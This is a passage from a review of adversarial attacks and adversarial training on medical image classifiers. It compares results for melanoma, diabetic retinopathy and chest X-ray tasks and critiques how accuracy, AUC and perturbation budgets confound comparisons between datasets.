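Xu and colleagues compared a two-class melanoma task, a multi-class diabetic retinopathy task on fundus photographs, and the 14 findings of ChestX-ray14. They tested ordinary PGD training and two methods of their own, MPAdvT and MAAdvT. MPAdvT leaves about half of the training batches unaltered and attacks the rest, using one to five steps and budgets from about 2.6/255 to 10/255. Dong and colleagues later included it in their comparison. MAAdvT adds a stability term, similar to the one in TRADES, that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies.

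| Training | Images | Melanoma | Diabetic retinopathy | Chest X-ray, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Standard | PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| PGD | PGD | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| MPAdvT | PGD | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| MAAdvT | PGD | 82.8% | 34.0% | – |

*Accuracy in the experiments of Xu and colleagues under 4-step PGD at 4/255. MAAdvT doesn't apply to multi-label tasks.*

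The X-ray network looks much more robust than the other two before any defence, but its accuracy isn't directly comparable with theirs because each X-ray has 14 labels. Its accuracy is presumably calculated over individual labels, so a single perturbation would have to reverse all 14 answers to bring it to 0%. In a linear model where the findings depended on unrelated pixel patterns of equal strength, an attack on all 14 would shift each score by only 1/√14, or 27%, as much as an attack on one. An attacker targeting a single finding doesn't face this difficulty. In one example, an attack aimed at hernia and mass raised their probabilities to 92% and 98%, while the probability of fluid, which was actually present, fell from 95% to 0.02%.

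Per-label accuracy can also be high when a network finds no disease. On an X-ray with one disease, answering "absent" for all 14 labels is 93% accurate. AUC avoids this problem, and the two measures can give very different results. Under another attack, in which a second network generates the perturbations, accuracy on validation images fell to 39.5%, but the AUC only fell from 0.807 to 0.748. The attack had probably raised most scores above the threshold for "present" without changing their order much. PGD lowered the AUC further, to 0.308.

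The results after adversarial training may be less impressive than they look. Xu and colleagues applied 14 kinds of ordinary change, such as blur, rotation and artificial snow, in small steps, and counted how often the prediction changed from one step to the next. After adversarial training with MPAdvT, this rate fell from 9.5% to 0.0% for melanoma, from 12.4% to 0.0% for retinopathy and from 38.1% to 0.3% for X-rays. The networks may have become very robust, but a network that gives every image the same answer would also score zero. If about four in five skin lesions in the test set were benign, always answering "benign" would give about 80% accuracy, close to the reported 80% to 83%. The paper doesn't give the AUC or clean accuracy after adversarial training, either of which would help show which explanation is right.

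Xu and colleagues also used a different architecture for each dataset, so the difference between the melanoma and retinopathy results is weak evidence that one kind of image is easier to defend.

### Which differences are established?

The number and balance of classes is the best-established reason results differ between datasets, because Ma and colleagues changed the classes within one X-ray collection and the limits on universal perturbations follow from simple arithmetic. Accuracy under attack isn't directly comparable between a two-class task and a seven-class task, even when the perturbations are limited to the same size.

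Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Mouton and colleagues used the same architecture, resolution and budget for all five tasks, and the loss still ranged from 2 to 12 points. The budget can't explain that difference, but the number of classes and training images also varied. Han and colleagues varied the number of images within a single X-ray collection, which better isolates the effect of training set size, but more data didn't help equally with every finding.

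Most of the other rankings of datasets are confounded with the perturbation budget. Joel and colleagues trained with the largest budget on the scans that recovered best, while Hirano and colleagues used the smallest perturbations on the images where retraining worked best. Rodriguez and colleagues reported their gains at a different budget for each dataset. None of these results shows that OCT, X-rays or skin images are inherently easier to defend.
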